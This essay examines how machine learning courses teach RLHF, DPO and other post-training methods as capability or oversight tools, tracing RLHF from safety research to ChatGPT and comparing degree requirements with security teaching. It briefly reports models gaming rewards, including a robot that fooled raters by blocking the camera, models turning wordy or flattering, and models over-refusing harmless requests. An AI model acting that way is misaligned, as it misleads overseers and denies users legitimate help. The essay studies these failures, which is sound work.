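# How machine learning teaching shapes which safety techniques practitioners use by default

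## What counts as a default, and the methods being taught

Machine learning practitioners build programs by training them on data instead of writing out the rules. They learn their methods from degree courses, textbooks, free online lessons and example code. In recent years these materials have begun to cover methods that bear on safety, especially training language models on human judgements of their answers. A teacher can present such a method as a way to improve a product or to control a model's behaviour, and that choice may affect which methods students use years later at work, when nobody is telling them which to choose.

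Suppose an insurance company hires a graduate and asks her to adapt a language model to answer customers' questions about claims. She downloads a model, collects two thousand past exchanges in which staff answered well, and reworks a training script from a course she took. She trains the model, and the error falls on the exchanges she held back for testing. Some answers are still stiff, so she asks two colleagues to choose between pairs of answers and trains the model again on their choices. The new version wins seven out of ten side-by-side comparisons. She reports the figure, and the company puts the model on its website.

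She did not ask anyone to try to make the model misbehave, check whether the new training had weakened its original refusals, or set a minimum score it had to reach before going on the website. Nobody is assigned to read a sample of its conversations next month. She may well have heard of all these steps, and she would have taken any of them if her manager had asked. The case is invented, but nothing in it is unusual.

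The graduate is a practitioner, meaning someone who trains, adapts or deploys machine learning models as part of their work. The term includes a researcher at a large laboratory and a web developer who connects a rented model to a shop's help page. It excludes students who have not yet started such work and people who only chat with a model. Her default techniques are the methods she used when nobody had asked for a particular one. If she had run an attack test because the insurer's rules demanded it, the test would be very little evidence of her defaults. A method can be a default whatever her reason for using it. She may have trained on preferences because a lecturer taught her to, because the script had an option for it, or because a colleague did the same last year.

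### The methods

Language models first learn to predict text, and a model that has learned nothing else makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, trained only to predict text, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. All training after the text-prediction stage is called post-training. Lambert reports that OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, improved its average score on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the post-training.

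The graduate's first round was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example answers for the model to imitate. SFT goes through each answer piece by piece and adjusts the model to make the next piece more probable. Lambert says this stage mainly teaches the question-and-answer format.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. In the standard recipe, developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions. They have people compare answers, and use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given answer. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike SFT, which works on one piece of text at a time, RLHF works on whole answers and also gives the model examples of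 what to avoid. The weak point is the score, which Lambert calls "at best a proxy objective". Too much training on it can raise the score without improving the answers, so developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the graduate could have used for her second round, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against the starting model. DPO needs no separate reward model, which makes it much easier to run.

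Training on verifiable rewards is reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer. The program might compare a sum with the known result, or run code against a set of tests. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets credit according to how far its score is above the group's average. Training on verifiable rewards would have been little use to the graduate, because no simple program can check whether a reply to a worried policyholder is good.

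The steps she left out are red-teaming, safety evaluation, interpretability and monitoring. In red-teaming, people or other models attack the model on purpose, for instance by posing as a customer who wants a neighbour's records. This produces examples of failure but does not show how common failure is. A safety evaluation is a fixed set of tests with a score. For example, a tester might send the model five hundred requests for private data, count how many it grants, and compare the count with that of last month's version. Interpretability is the study of the numbers inside the network to find out what produces a given behaviour. Monitoring starts once the model is in use. People or programs watch its inputs and outputs, and raise an alarm or cut the model off when something looks wrong.

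### Capability tools and oversight tools

A capability tool is a method taught as a way to improve a model's performance or usefulness. An oversight tool is a method taught as a way for people to detect, judge or stop unwanted model behaviour. Both terms describe how a method is taught, so the same method can be either. A lecturer who uses a test set to rank models by accuracy is teaching evaluation as a capability tool. A lecturer who sets a pass mark on the same test set and asks what should happen to a model that fails is teaching it as an oversight tool. Interpretability can likewise be taught as a way to debug an inaccurate classifier or to look for behaviour the developers didn't want.

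Preference training is the hardest method to classify by name alone. Lambert describes it as aligning a model to human preferences, with a smaller gain in capability, and describes post-training in general as making models more useful. A teacher could use that account to accurately present preference training as a way to align models or as a way to make them more useful.

Refusal training does not fit neatly under either capability or oversight. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, often by SFT on example refusals or by preference pairs in which the refusal is the better answer. The aim is restraint, so it is hardly a capability tool, and a model that also refuses harmless requests becomes less useful. (Lambert gives over-refusal its own heading in his chapter on over-optimization.) But refusal training does not show anyone how the model behaves. The graduate's model might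 refuse in every example she tries and then comply when the first customer rephrases the request, and the training would not alert her. It becomes part of oversight only when someone measures how often the refusals hold and acts on the result. A course that teaches refusal training without this step should be noted separately, under neither heading.

### Four questions to put to a course

Since the name of a method settles so little, the course material has to supply the answer. Four questions help to get it out.

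1. What does the reward or label measure? It might record which of two answers a rater liked, whether a sum came out right, or whether a reply gave away private data.
2. What earns the marks? Students work towards the number that decides their grade, whatever the lecture slides said about safety.
3. Do students see the method fail? Preference training has some well-known failures to choose from. One is length bias, in which longer answers collect higher scores and the model becomes wordy.
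4. Does anyone use the result to accept or block a model? A score that nobody acts on is information at most.

The questions are a home-made test for comparing courses. They do not come from a published rubric and have not been validated against what graduates later do.

Two hypothetical assignments share most of their code. In the first, students train a reward model on public preference data, tune a language model against it, and are graded on the share of comparisons the tuned model wins. In the second, students receive the finished models, must find ten prompts on which the score goes up while the answer gets worse, and are graded only on a page they write about whether they would release the model. The answer to question 1 is the same for both, since the label still records what raters liked, but the other three answers differ. Anyone who looked only at the syllabus would find "RLHF"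 in both and put them in the same category.

The answers should not be added up into a grade. Coursework rarely ends in a real release, so a "no" to question 4 is weak evidence about a course's purpose. A "no" to question 3 is stronger evidence, because a teacher needs only one slide to show a failure.

### A buffer overflow, for comparison

Secure programming makes a good comparison because researchers have studied its teaching for longer, and because the mistakes are visible on the page. Almansoori, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Textbook Underflow*, illustrate the classic one with a few lines of C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand:

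```c
int main(int argc, char *argv[]) {
    char buf[20];
    strcpy(buf, argv[1]); }
```

The second line sets aside 20 bytes of memory, called a buffer. The third copies into it the text the user typed when starting the program. C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, so 19 characters fit. strcpy copies the whole text without checking the buffer's size, so if the user typed 200 characters, 181 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. This usually crashes the program, which is what students tend to worry about. But the neighbouring memory can also hold the address the program will jump to when the function finishes, and an attacker who chooses the text carefully can replace that address and run their own commands. Functions like strcpy are called unsafe because they easily let an attacker in if a programmer uses them carelessly.

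The bounded alternative that Almansoori and colleagues give is `strncpy(buf, argv[1], 20)`, which never writes more than 20 bytes. That stops the overflow and leaves a smaller trap. As CMU SEI's *STR03-C. Do not inadvertently truncate a string* warns (it is part of a widely used set of secure coding rules), strncpy does not guarantee the zero byte at the end. Give it 20 characters or more and it fills the buffer completely, and later code that looks for the end of the text reads on into other memory. A careful programmer leaves room and adds the zero byte by hand:

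```c
strncpy(buf, argv[1], 19);
buf[19] = '\0';
```

Some programmers have now given up on strncpy as well. In June 2026 Kees Cook (2026) asked for its final removal from the Linux kernel, after six years of work and 362 changes by 70 contributors. A month later Liber (2026), in *strncpy*, proposed that the C standards committee drop it from the language. He points out that the function began as a way to fill fixed-length name fields and was never meant as a safer strcpy. He also argues that more than four decades of warnings in textbooks, talks and compiler messages have not worked. He is arguing for removal and doesn't measure what teaching achieved, so this is an experienced engineer's complaint more than a finding. But buffer overflows clearly persist. *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, calls them "unforgivable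 defects" because manufacturers keep shipping them even though the fixes are old and well known.

The graduate's case is fairly similar. Her model, like strcpy, works well on all well-intentioned input, and problems start when a user means harm. The gap in her training is harder to measure, though, because a researcher can count the uses of "strcpy" in a textbook but can't search for a red-teaming exercise that nobody assigned.

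### Why training might fix a field's tools

The idea that practitioners keep using the tools they learned as students is also taken seriously outside computing. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists learn their trade less from general laws than from worked problems, the kind that students meet in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of chapters. He called these exemplars. He noted that students often report understanding a chapter perfectly but being unable to do the exercises. They overcome this by seeing the new problem as like one they have already solved. For example, Newton's second law, f = ma, becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²) for a falling body and mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²) for a pendulum, and students learn to make such conversions by doing problems, without a general rule to follow.

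Students also learn from exemplars what finished work looks like. Kuhn (1962) held that a scientist acquires theory, methods and standards together, "usually in an inextricable mixture", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists serving as the standard for judging new solutions among an exemplar's functions. By extension, a graduate whose fine-tuning exercises all ended with a win rate has learned to treat the win rate as the last step of fine-tuning. Kuhn himself was writing about scientists, not engineers working to a launch date.

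Kuhn said little about how exemplars get from teacher to student, or whether they differ between departments. In *Drawing Theories Apart*, the historian David Kaiser took up those questions by following a single tool, the Feynman diagram. Richard Feynman introduced his diagrams in 1948 to keep track of long calculations about electromagnetic forces, and hardly anyone at his first presentation could follow them. Kaiser compared physicists' work before and after they met people who already used the diagrams. Individuals and whole departments in regular contact with such people used the diagrams often, while those without contact did not use them, even years after full descriptions had appeared in print. The contact was usually a form of teaching, such as an adviser with graduate students or a group of young researchers working side by side. Kaiser's finding about contact bears most directly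 on the graduate, who has read about red-teaming but does not do it.

One exception was a small group in the Soviet Union who, as far as Kaiser could find, learned the diagrams from publications alone. They became competent at one way of calculating but missed the more improvised uses that spread by word of mouth. Machine learning may resemble the Soviet case more than the usual one, because its tools are shared as code that runs on the first try. A student can get preference training working by following a web page, without meeting anyone who knows when it goes wrong.

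Kaiser also found that physicists kept using the diagrams after the calculations for which Feynman had devised them came to look hopeless for the problems of the early and mid-1950s. They adjusted the diagrams and discarded other tools instead. Part of the appeal, at least in the United States, was that the diagrams gave physics departments calculations that a roomful of students could repeat. Four years after the war, those departments were granting three times as many doctorates a year as at the pre-war peak.

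## How training on human feedback moved from safety research into ordinary courses

In reinforcement learning, a programmer normally writes a formula, called the reward function, that scores what the program does. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The formula would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version tends to produce a robot that scores well without scrambling the egg properly. They linked this difficulty to recent worries about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems".

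They solved this by showing a person two video clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asking which was better. They trained a reward model on these choices and trained the program to score well with it. Others had trained programs on human ratings before, mostly in much simpler settings. With 700 comparisons, this method nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

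OpenAI and DeepMind both presented the paper as safety research. OpenAI's announcement of 13 June 2017, *Learning from human preferences*, opens with the need for safe AI systems and describes the post as typical of its safety team's work. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* places the collaboration under "technical AI Safety". But the paper's first paragraph also gives a second motive, which is to extend reinforcement learning to many more tasks by learning goals from people.

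The 2017 team openly reported failures. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers drew thick white lines in the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. In a test on the video game Pong, the researchers based the comparisons on the game's score instead of a person's judgment. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it volleyed endlessly.

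### From summaries to ChatGPT

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) then extended the method to language, using it to continue texts in a given style and to summarise, and called such work important for both capability and safety. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* says the aim was to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". The raters preferred summaries made of whole sentences copied from the source, so the models learned to copy.

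Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their raters more closely and collected nearly 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of their smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%. The team also deliberately pushed the training too far, and the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to the raters' preferences.

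"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" gives alignment with the designer's wishes as its main motivation. It describes its methods as "generic techniques" for any task whose results people can evaluate, and warns that someone could use them to make a model more manipulative.

In March 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the requests customers typed into OpenAI's test page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that required answers to use only a supplied text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

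The results on harm were more mixed. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when testers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually follow the user's instruction even when doing so could cause harm. A student who knows only that RLHF "aligned" GPT-3 would probably not expect the resulting model to follow harmful instructions.

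At the end of the same year, OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, which was trained by the same methods with small changes in how OpenAI collected the data. In the launch post, OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful outputs, and attributed the model's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers. Millions of people could now try the product, and RLHF was the part of its training with an unfamiliar name. Lambert recalls that RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training in early 2023.

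### What the training maximises

The mathematics is short, and it explains why the purpose of RLHF is so easy to change. Let x be a question, y an answer and r(x, y) the reward for that answer. Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the model in training, each treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers. RLHF tries to

```
maximise   E[ r(x, y) ]  −  β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )
```

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. β sets the strength of the penalty.

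Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on a known solution to this problem:

```
π(y | x)  =  π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )  /  Z(x)
```

The best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rewriting the objective as β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and this distribution shows why. A divergence can't be negative, so the objective is highest when the two are equal.

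Suppose a user asks for a stranger's home address, and the starting model is equally likely to refuse or to supply it. If β is 1 and the reward is 2 for refusing and 0 for supplying the address, refusing has a weight of 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69 and supplying it has a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing each weight by their sum gives an 88% chance of refusing and a 12% chance of supplying the address. The table compares this model with two other possible ones.

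| Refuses / supplies | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 88% / 12% | 1.76 | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| 100% / 0% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

The model that always refuses earns more reward but scores lower overall because of the penalty. With β at 0.5 the best model would refuse 98% of the time, and with β at 4 only 62%. No finite reward brings the probability of the unwanted answer to zero. With β at 1, getting it below one in a thousand takes a reward gap of about 7. The remaining probability hardly matters to someone polishing the tone of a help page, but it matters a good deal if the unwanted 12% consists of home addresses.

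If the rewards are swapped, the model supplies the address 88% of the time, and nothing else in the calculation changes. If the two answers are replaced with a right and a wrong solution to a sum, the same numbers describe training in arithmetic. Nothing in the algorithm shows whether it is being used for helpfulness, mathematics or safety, so a student has to learn that from the teacher or from the data the teacher hands out.

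OpenAI once made a version of the swap by accident. During the 2019 work, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while being optimized for the opposite of what its trainers wanted. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes the result as "maximally bad output".

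### Cheaper methods and checkable answers

DPO, published in May 2023, comes from reading the solution backwards. If the best model follows from the reward, the reward can also be recovered from the model, as β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same question. In the example, refusing went from 50% to 88% and supplying from 50% to 12%, and the difference between the logs of those two ratios is 2, exactly the gap in reward. The language model can therefore do the reward model's job. Rafailov and colleagues train it directly on pairs of answers, with the loss

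```
−log σ( β log[π(better)/π₀(better)] − β log[π(worse)/π₀(worse)] )
```

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older method.

Rafailov and colleagues mention safety as one reason for wanting control over a model's behaviour, but they spend far more of the paper on stability, computing requirements and ease of use. Later reference works repeat that emphasis. For example, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) recommends the method because it reduces complexity and makes training more stable. Adoption was slow at first. Lambert says no influential model used DPO until the autumn of 2023, when developers of open models found that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step. It then dominated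 open models through 2024.

The next change removed human judgement from the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open model and its full training recipe, named a final stage "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards". A couple of months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular with its R1 model in January 2025. By Lambert's figures, R1's reinforcement learning used about 5% as much computing time as its initial training on text. By the end of 2025, developers of another open model, Olmo 3.1, were running this stage for four weeks on about 200 processors.

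A program that checks a sum isn't affected by a confident tone, which removes one weakness of human feedback. But it also can't judge whether a model should reveal someone's home address. In a course that uses only verifiable rewards, students may never have to ask whose judgement the model is learning.

### Into the lecture hall, under a new name

General courses began teaching RLHF within months of ChatGPT's release. By early 2023, Stanford's CS224N, a widely followed course on language processing with free recordings, had a lecture on prompting, instruction fine-tuning and RLHF. In spring 2024 the lecture on these methods was called "Post-training". Archit Sharma, one of the DPO paper's three lead authors, taught it and covered DPO, which was then a year old.

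This course's timing fits a practitioner's account of the field, though one course doesn't establish a trend. In *Lecture 1* of his free course, Lambert places the shift from "RLHF" to "post-training" in 2024. By then, recipes had grown beyond InstructGPT's three steps, DPO had spread, and people had come to see RLHF as one tool that a developer might not need. He describes 2025 as the year of verifiable rewards and complex recipes, and 2026 as the year of training agents that act over many steps.

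Courses and textbooks still use the word "alignment", but its meaning has narrowed. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DPO as an "alignment method", and Stanford's CS336 kept the word in the title of an assignment devoted largely to mathematical reasoning. In 2017 the word was tied to a worry about powerful systems with the wrong goals, whereas in a chapter on DPO it usually means that a model's answers match a set of recorded preferences. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense, but a lecture can easily omit that caveat. "Post-training" is a more modest term because it describes only when the training happens, but it also doesn't indicate that anyone ever had a safety reason for it.

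Lambert's slide on why people made RLHF shows how teaching can leave out the technique's origins in safety research. It gives three reasons: judging a poem is easier than writing a masterpiece, a helpful answer is easier to recognise than to define, and the likeliest continuation of a text isn't always the most useful. All three are true, and the first two are close to the scrambled-egg argument of 2017, but none mentions safety. The current web edition of his book does mention safety, as an early and popular example of what RLHF is good for.

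The course takes care to teach future product builders how the method fails. In the same lecture, students learn that models trained this way may become wordy, flatter the user, or refuse a harmless question about how to kill (stop) a Linux process.

### The dispute over whether RLHF is safety work

RLHF began as safety research and became a standard way to build products, and some safety researchers thought it had mostly sped up commercial AI rather than helped safety. Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper, answered them in a January 2023 essay. He argued that the simplest plausible plan for aligning an AI system is to have people evaluate its actions and to train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected this plan to run into trouble when people could no longer judge the consequences of an action, or when a system behaved well only until it had a chance to misbehave. But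 the proposed remedies, such as giving the human judge help from other AI systems, also depend on learning from expensive human judgements, which most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered impractical. He worked on RLHF to show that the basic version could work in practice, so that people would start on the remedies.

The older papers support his account of the motive. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate a model's output, and suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people. Both statements predate ChatGPT, so they weren't made up after its release to justify the work.

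The motive for developing RLHF doesn't settle whether it works, and Christiano rejected the idea that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment. Later in 2023, Stephen Casper and a large group of co-authors published a survey of RLHF's limits that separated problems better engineering might fix from ones that call for a different method. Their second group includes people's inability to judge difficult work and the impossibility of representing a divided society with a single reward function. InstructGPT is a small example of the latter problem. Its contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and OpenAI saved money by collecting only one contractor's label for most comparisons.

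A sharper criticism is that work on capability has been labelled as safety. The InstructGPT paper reports that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, for less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 originally. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was better value than training larger models, which is also a commercial argument. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues named the general problem "safetywashing", after finding that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. Their evidence concerns benchmarks and not RLHF itself, but RLHF raises a similar problem. When one method makes a model both more useful and better behaved, a good safety score doesn't show how much of the effort went into safety.

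Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a developer gives up to make a model aligned, and they argue that companies may never adopt a technique with a high alignment tax. On that view, RLHF's usefulness is an advantage because it gets a safety method into real products. This explains fairly well why RLHF spread, but it is a weaker defence of the research, because companies might have adopted such a useful technique without help from safety teams. Christiano's answer was that RLHF made little commercial difference at the time, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well. That answer is less convincing now if Lambert is right that many companies doubted in 2023 whether they needed RLHF and that those that embraced it early came out ahead.

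A footnote in the InstructGPT paper may be its most useful part for anyone judging a course. It says that companies already routinely fine-tuned models on human data, but that they wanted good performance on their own use case, while OpenAI wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. The paper that set the standard recipe therefore distinguished safety work from product work by purpose, because the procedure was the same.

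More recently, researchers have treated the adoption of RLHF as settled and asked how far to rely on it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call it "a default ingredient in many LLM pipelines". They say it spread because it is moderate in cost, is easy to add to other training, and makes an erratic model usable. They also take seriously the safety rationale that harmful behaviour becomes less likely if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour. But this assumes that raters recognise good behaviour and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. The first assumption failed in 2017, when a robot trained on human feedback fooled raters by placing its hand between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

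Dung and Mai would therefore use RLHF as one layer of protection among several, and they worry about layers that fail together. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only one time in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, the chance is still one in ten. Dung and Mai tentatively find that current alignment techniques share many of their weaknesses. They leave monitoring and safety evaluations out of the comparison because these work differently, by limiting the harm from a model whose training has not fully succeeded. For that reason, they consider both steps, which the graduate at the insurance company skipped, promising additional layers.

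## What degrees require, in AI safety and in security

Stanford students could hear about RLHF in early 2023 because the teachers of one course chose to include it, and they could have dropped it a year later. A degree requirement usually outlasts the lecturer, and it reaches students who would never have picked the subject. If every future practitioner had to attack a model before graduating, or set a pass mark for one, the graduate at the insurance company might have done both out of habit. The existing surveys of degrees and syllabi don't count requirements of that kind. They mostly count courses and sessions on AI ethics, so much of the work in using them is deciding what can be inferred about technique from an ethics requirement.

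### How a topic becomes compulsory

In the United States, degree requirements start with recommendations. About once a decade, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, and the IEEE Computer Society publish guidelines for undergraduate degrees. Eaton and Epstein write in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* that research universities, liberal arts colleges and community colleges worldwide use them. AAAI, a society for AI researchers, helped produce the latest edition, CS2023. The guidelines divide computer science into 17 areas and list topics under each. ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) defines a core topic as one that every graduate must know, and puts the whole core at 270 classroom hours. At about 40 hours per course, that is just under seven courses.

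The ACM and IEEE-Computer Society curriculum guidelines use the word "must", but nobody enforces them. The *CS2013 final report* describes the previous edition as "guidance, not as a minimal standard". It also says that the detailed model courses in the 2001 edition did not seem to have much impact on the courses universities designed. In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) looked for documentation of any university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum and found none.

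Accreditation has more force, because an outside body inspects the degree against written criteria. Since 2019, ABET, which accredits computing degrees in the US, has required the curriculum to include principles and practices for secure computing, though it lets the university decide the number of hours. Accreditation is voluntary, and several of the best-known computer science departments don't have it.

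The department then decides which courses its students have to pass. Muzny and colleagues say a new degree can take one or two years to get through a university's approvals, and they suspect this is why universities so often add an AI concentration to an existing degree instead. A department can also follow a guideline without creating a course, by asking instructors to fit the topic into existing ones.

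ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the AI chapter of CS2023, suggests a 44-hour machine learning course. It recommends spending four of those hours on applications and societal impact, spread through the term. A lecturer who falls behind will find those four hours easier to cut than the material on neural networks.

### Security took twenty-five years

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. One way it got in was a buffer overflow: it sent 536 characters to a service that had set aside 512 bytes and read its input with gets, a C function that, like strcpy, never checks the length. The usual estimate, a rough guess even at the time, is that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those then connected. Before the end of the year the US Defense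 Department was funding an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

Degrees changed much more slowly. In 1999 the US National Security Agency named the first seven universities as centres of academic excellence in information security, and the scheme has since grown to several hundred. It recognises universities with a good security programme, but students taking the ordinary computer science degree at those universities need not take any part of that programme.

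The committee for the 2013 guidelines began work in 2010 by writing to about 3,500 department chairs and directors of studies. Only 201 replied, but they reported a strong need for security as a topic in its own right. Reviewers had made the same point before the interim edition of 2008. That edition's committee felt that creating new areas was outside its remit and left the matter for the next full revision, which delayed the change until 2013.

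The result was an area with nine core hours. Two of them cover defensive programming, with examples that include buffer overflows and SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. The chapter, which ACM's *PS* reproduces, requires students to explain why a program must check its input "in the face of adversarial control of the input channel". It also requires them to write correct input-checking code, which is effectively an oversight tool.

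The chapter counts another 63.5 core hours in other areas as security. This is generous, because the total includes two hours on operating system scheduling and eight on general software development methods, which a lecturer could easily teach without mentioning attackers.

Computer science students could still avoid studying security. In 2016 CloudPassage, a security software company, reviewed the requirements of 121 American computer science programmes. None of the ten highest-ranked programmes required a security course, and three did not offer one even as an elective. CloudPassage had an interest in a shortage of trained people, but degree requirements are public, so anyone could check them. Jack Cable, then a Stanford student, did a similar count for *Harvard Business Review* in 2019 and found that only one of the top 24 programmes, at the University of California, San Diego, required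 a security course.

These counts can miss security taught within other courses. A student with no compulsory security course may have spent three weeks on buffer overflows in a compulsory operating systems course, which is roughly what the 2013 guidelines recommended. But a topic that every course is meant to cover can end up missing from all of them without anyone having decided to remove it.

The US government has since pushed harder. In February 2023 Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, urged universities in a speech at Carnegie Mellon to build security into computer science coursework and to teach memory-safe languages, which stop a program from writing past the end of a buffer. That December CISA asked the public how to get security into computer science degrees, among other questions about secure software. CISA has no power over any curriculum, so it could only try to persuade. ABET's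 criterion is probably the only outside pressure on American departments that sets a requirement they can fail.

### AI in the 2023 guidelines

CS2023 changed the core hours for both subjects. Under the 2013 edition, programmes had to cover all of the Tier 1 core and at least 80% of the Tier 2 core. CS2023 has a single core for all programmes. The official figures follow.

| Area | 2013, Tier 1 | 2013, Tier 2 | 2023 core |
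|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Security | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Society, ethics and the profession | 11 | 5 | 18 |
| All areas | 165 | 143 | 270 |

Security's core hours fell from nine to six, but the minimum a programme had to teach arguably rose. Under the 2013 guidelines, a programme could skip a fifth of Tier 2, about 29 hours, and still comply, so it could have dropped all six Tier 2 security hours and all ten AI hours. Counted this way, the guaranteed minimum rose from three hours to six for security and from zero to 12 for AI. (Muzny and colleagues write that the 2013 committee gave AI no core hours, which is true only of Tier 1.) ACM says that the hours for security still come from all 16 of the other areas, and that cybersecurity has become a discipline with its own guidelines, published in 2017. Having a separate discipline is good for specialists, but it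 may also make it easier for an ordinary department to leave security to them.

The AI chapter does not mention alignment, in either its broad or its narrow sense, or training on human feedback. Their absence from the core is weak evidence of a judgement against them, because the core covers machine learning only briefly. It gives the subject four hours and treats neural networks "without details of the calculations". Gradient descent, which developers use to train nearly all neural networks, appears only in the next tier, for programmes that go deeper.

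The optional lists are better evidence because space was less limited. They include Gaussian processes and the neural tangent kernel, which most practitioners will never need. Their closest topic to RLHF is "Learning from demonstration and inverse RL", in which a program infers a person's goal from their behavior. They also include interpretability, with two standard methods for working out which inputs drove a prediction.

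Oversight appears once in the core, under "Human autonomy and oversight/regulations/legal requirements", one of six items in an overview of AI's effects on society. The three hours on applications and societal impact must cover that overview, a worked application and an introduction to generative models. If a lecturer divided the three hours evenly among these topics, and the overview's hour evenly among its items, the item that includes oversight would get ten minutes. The robotics list also has an entry for human oversight and control, but no part of robotics is core.

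The core covers evaluation better. It includes keeping test data separate from training data, measuring performance, and understanding a model's shortcomings and the implications of its decisions. One suggested learning outcome is that students can explain what can go wrong in an evaluation, meaning what can make a performance figure inaccurate. This teaches students to measure capability carefully. Another outcome is closer to oversight, because students must describe how generative models fail and how the failures could affect their use in an application. A teacher could build on that outcome to show students the method failing.

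Students following the 2013 security chapter had to anticipate a hostile user and write code to stop them. In the AI chapter, by contrast, the opponents are players in games such as Connect Four and the rival network in one optional training method. No part of the AI core requires students to build or test a defence against a malicious user. Learning outcomes in both editions are suggestions, so a department can do more, but it would have to do so on its own initiative.

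The drafting history suggests why. According to ACM's *Principles and Processes* (2024), 182 educators from 30 countries answered a survey on the core topics in the summer of 2023. That October, the AI committee asked two communities of AI researchers and teachers to comment on a late draft. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) records the main comments and the committee's replies. One reviewer called the draft "very archaic" and said a student who followed it could not get a job in AI. The reviewer wanted deep learning throughout, as well as MLOps, the practice of running models in production, which normally includes monitoring them. The committee replied that the core was a minimal set and that students heading for AI careers would take electives.

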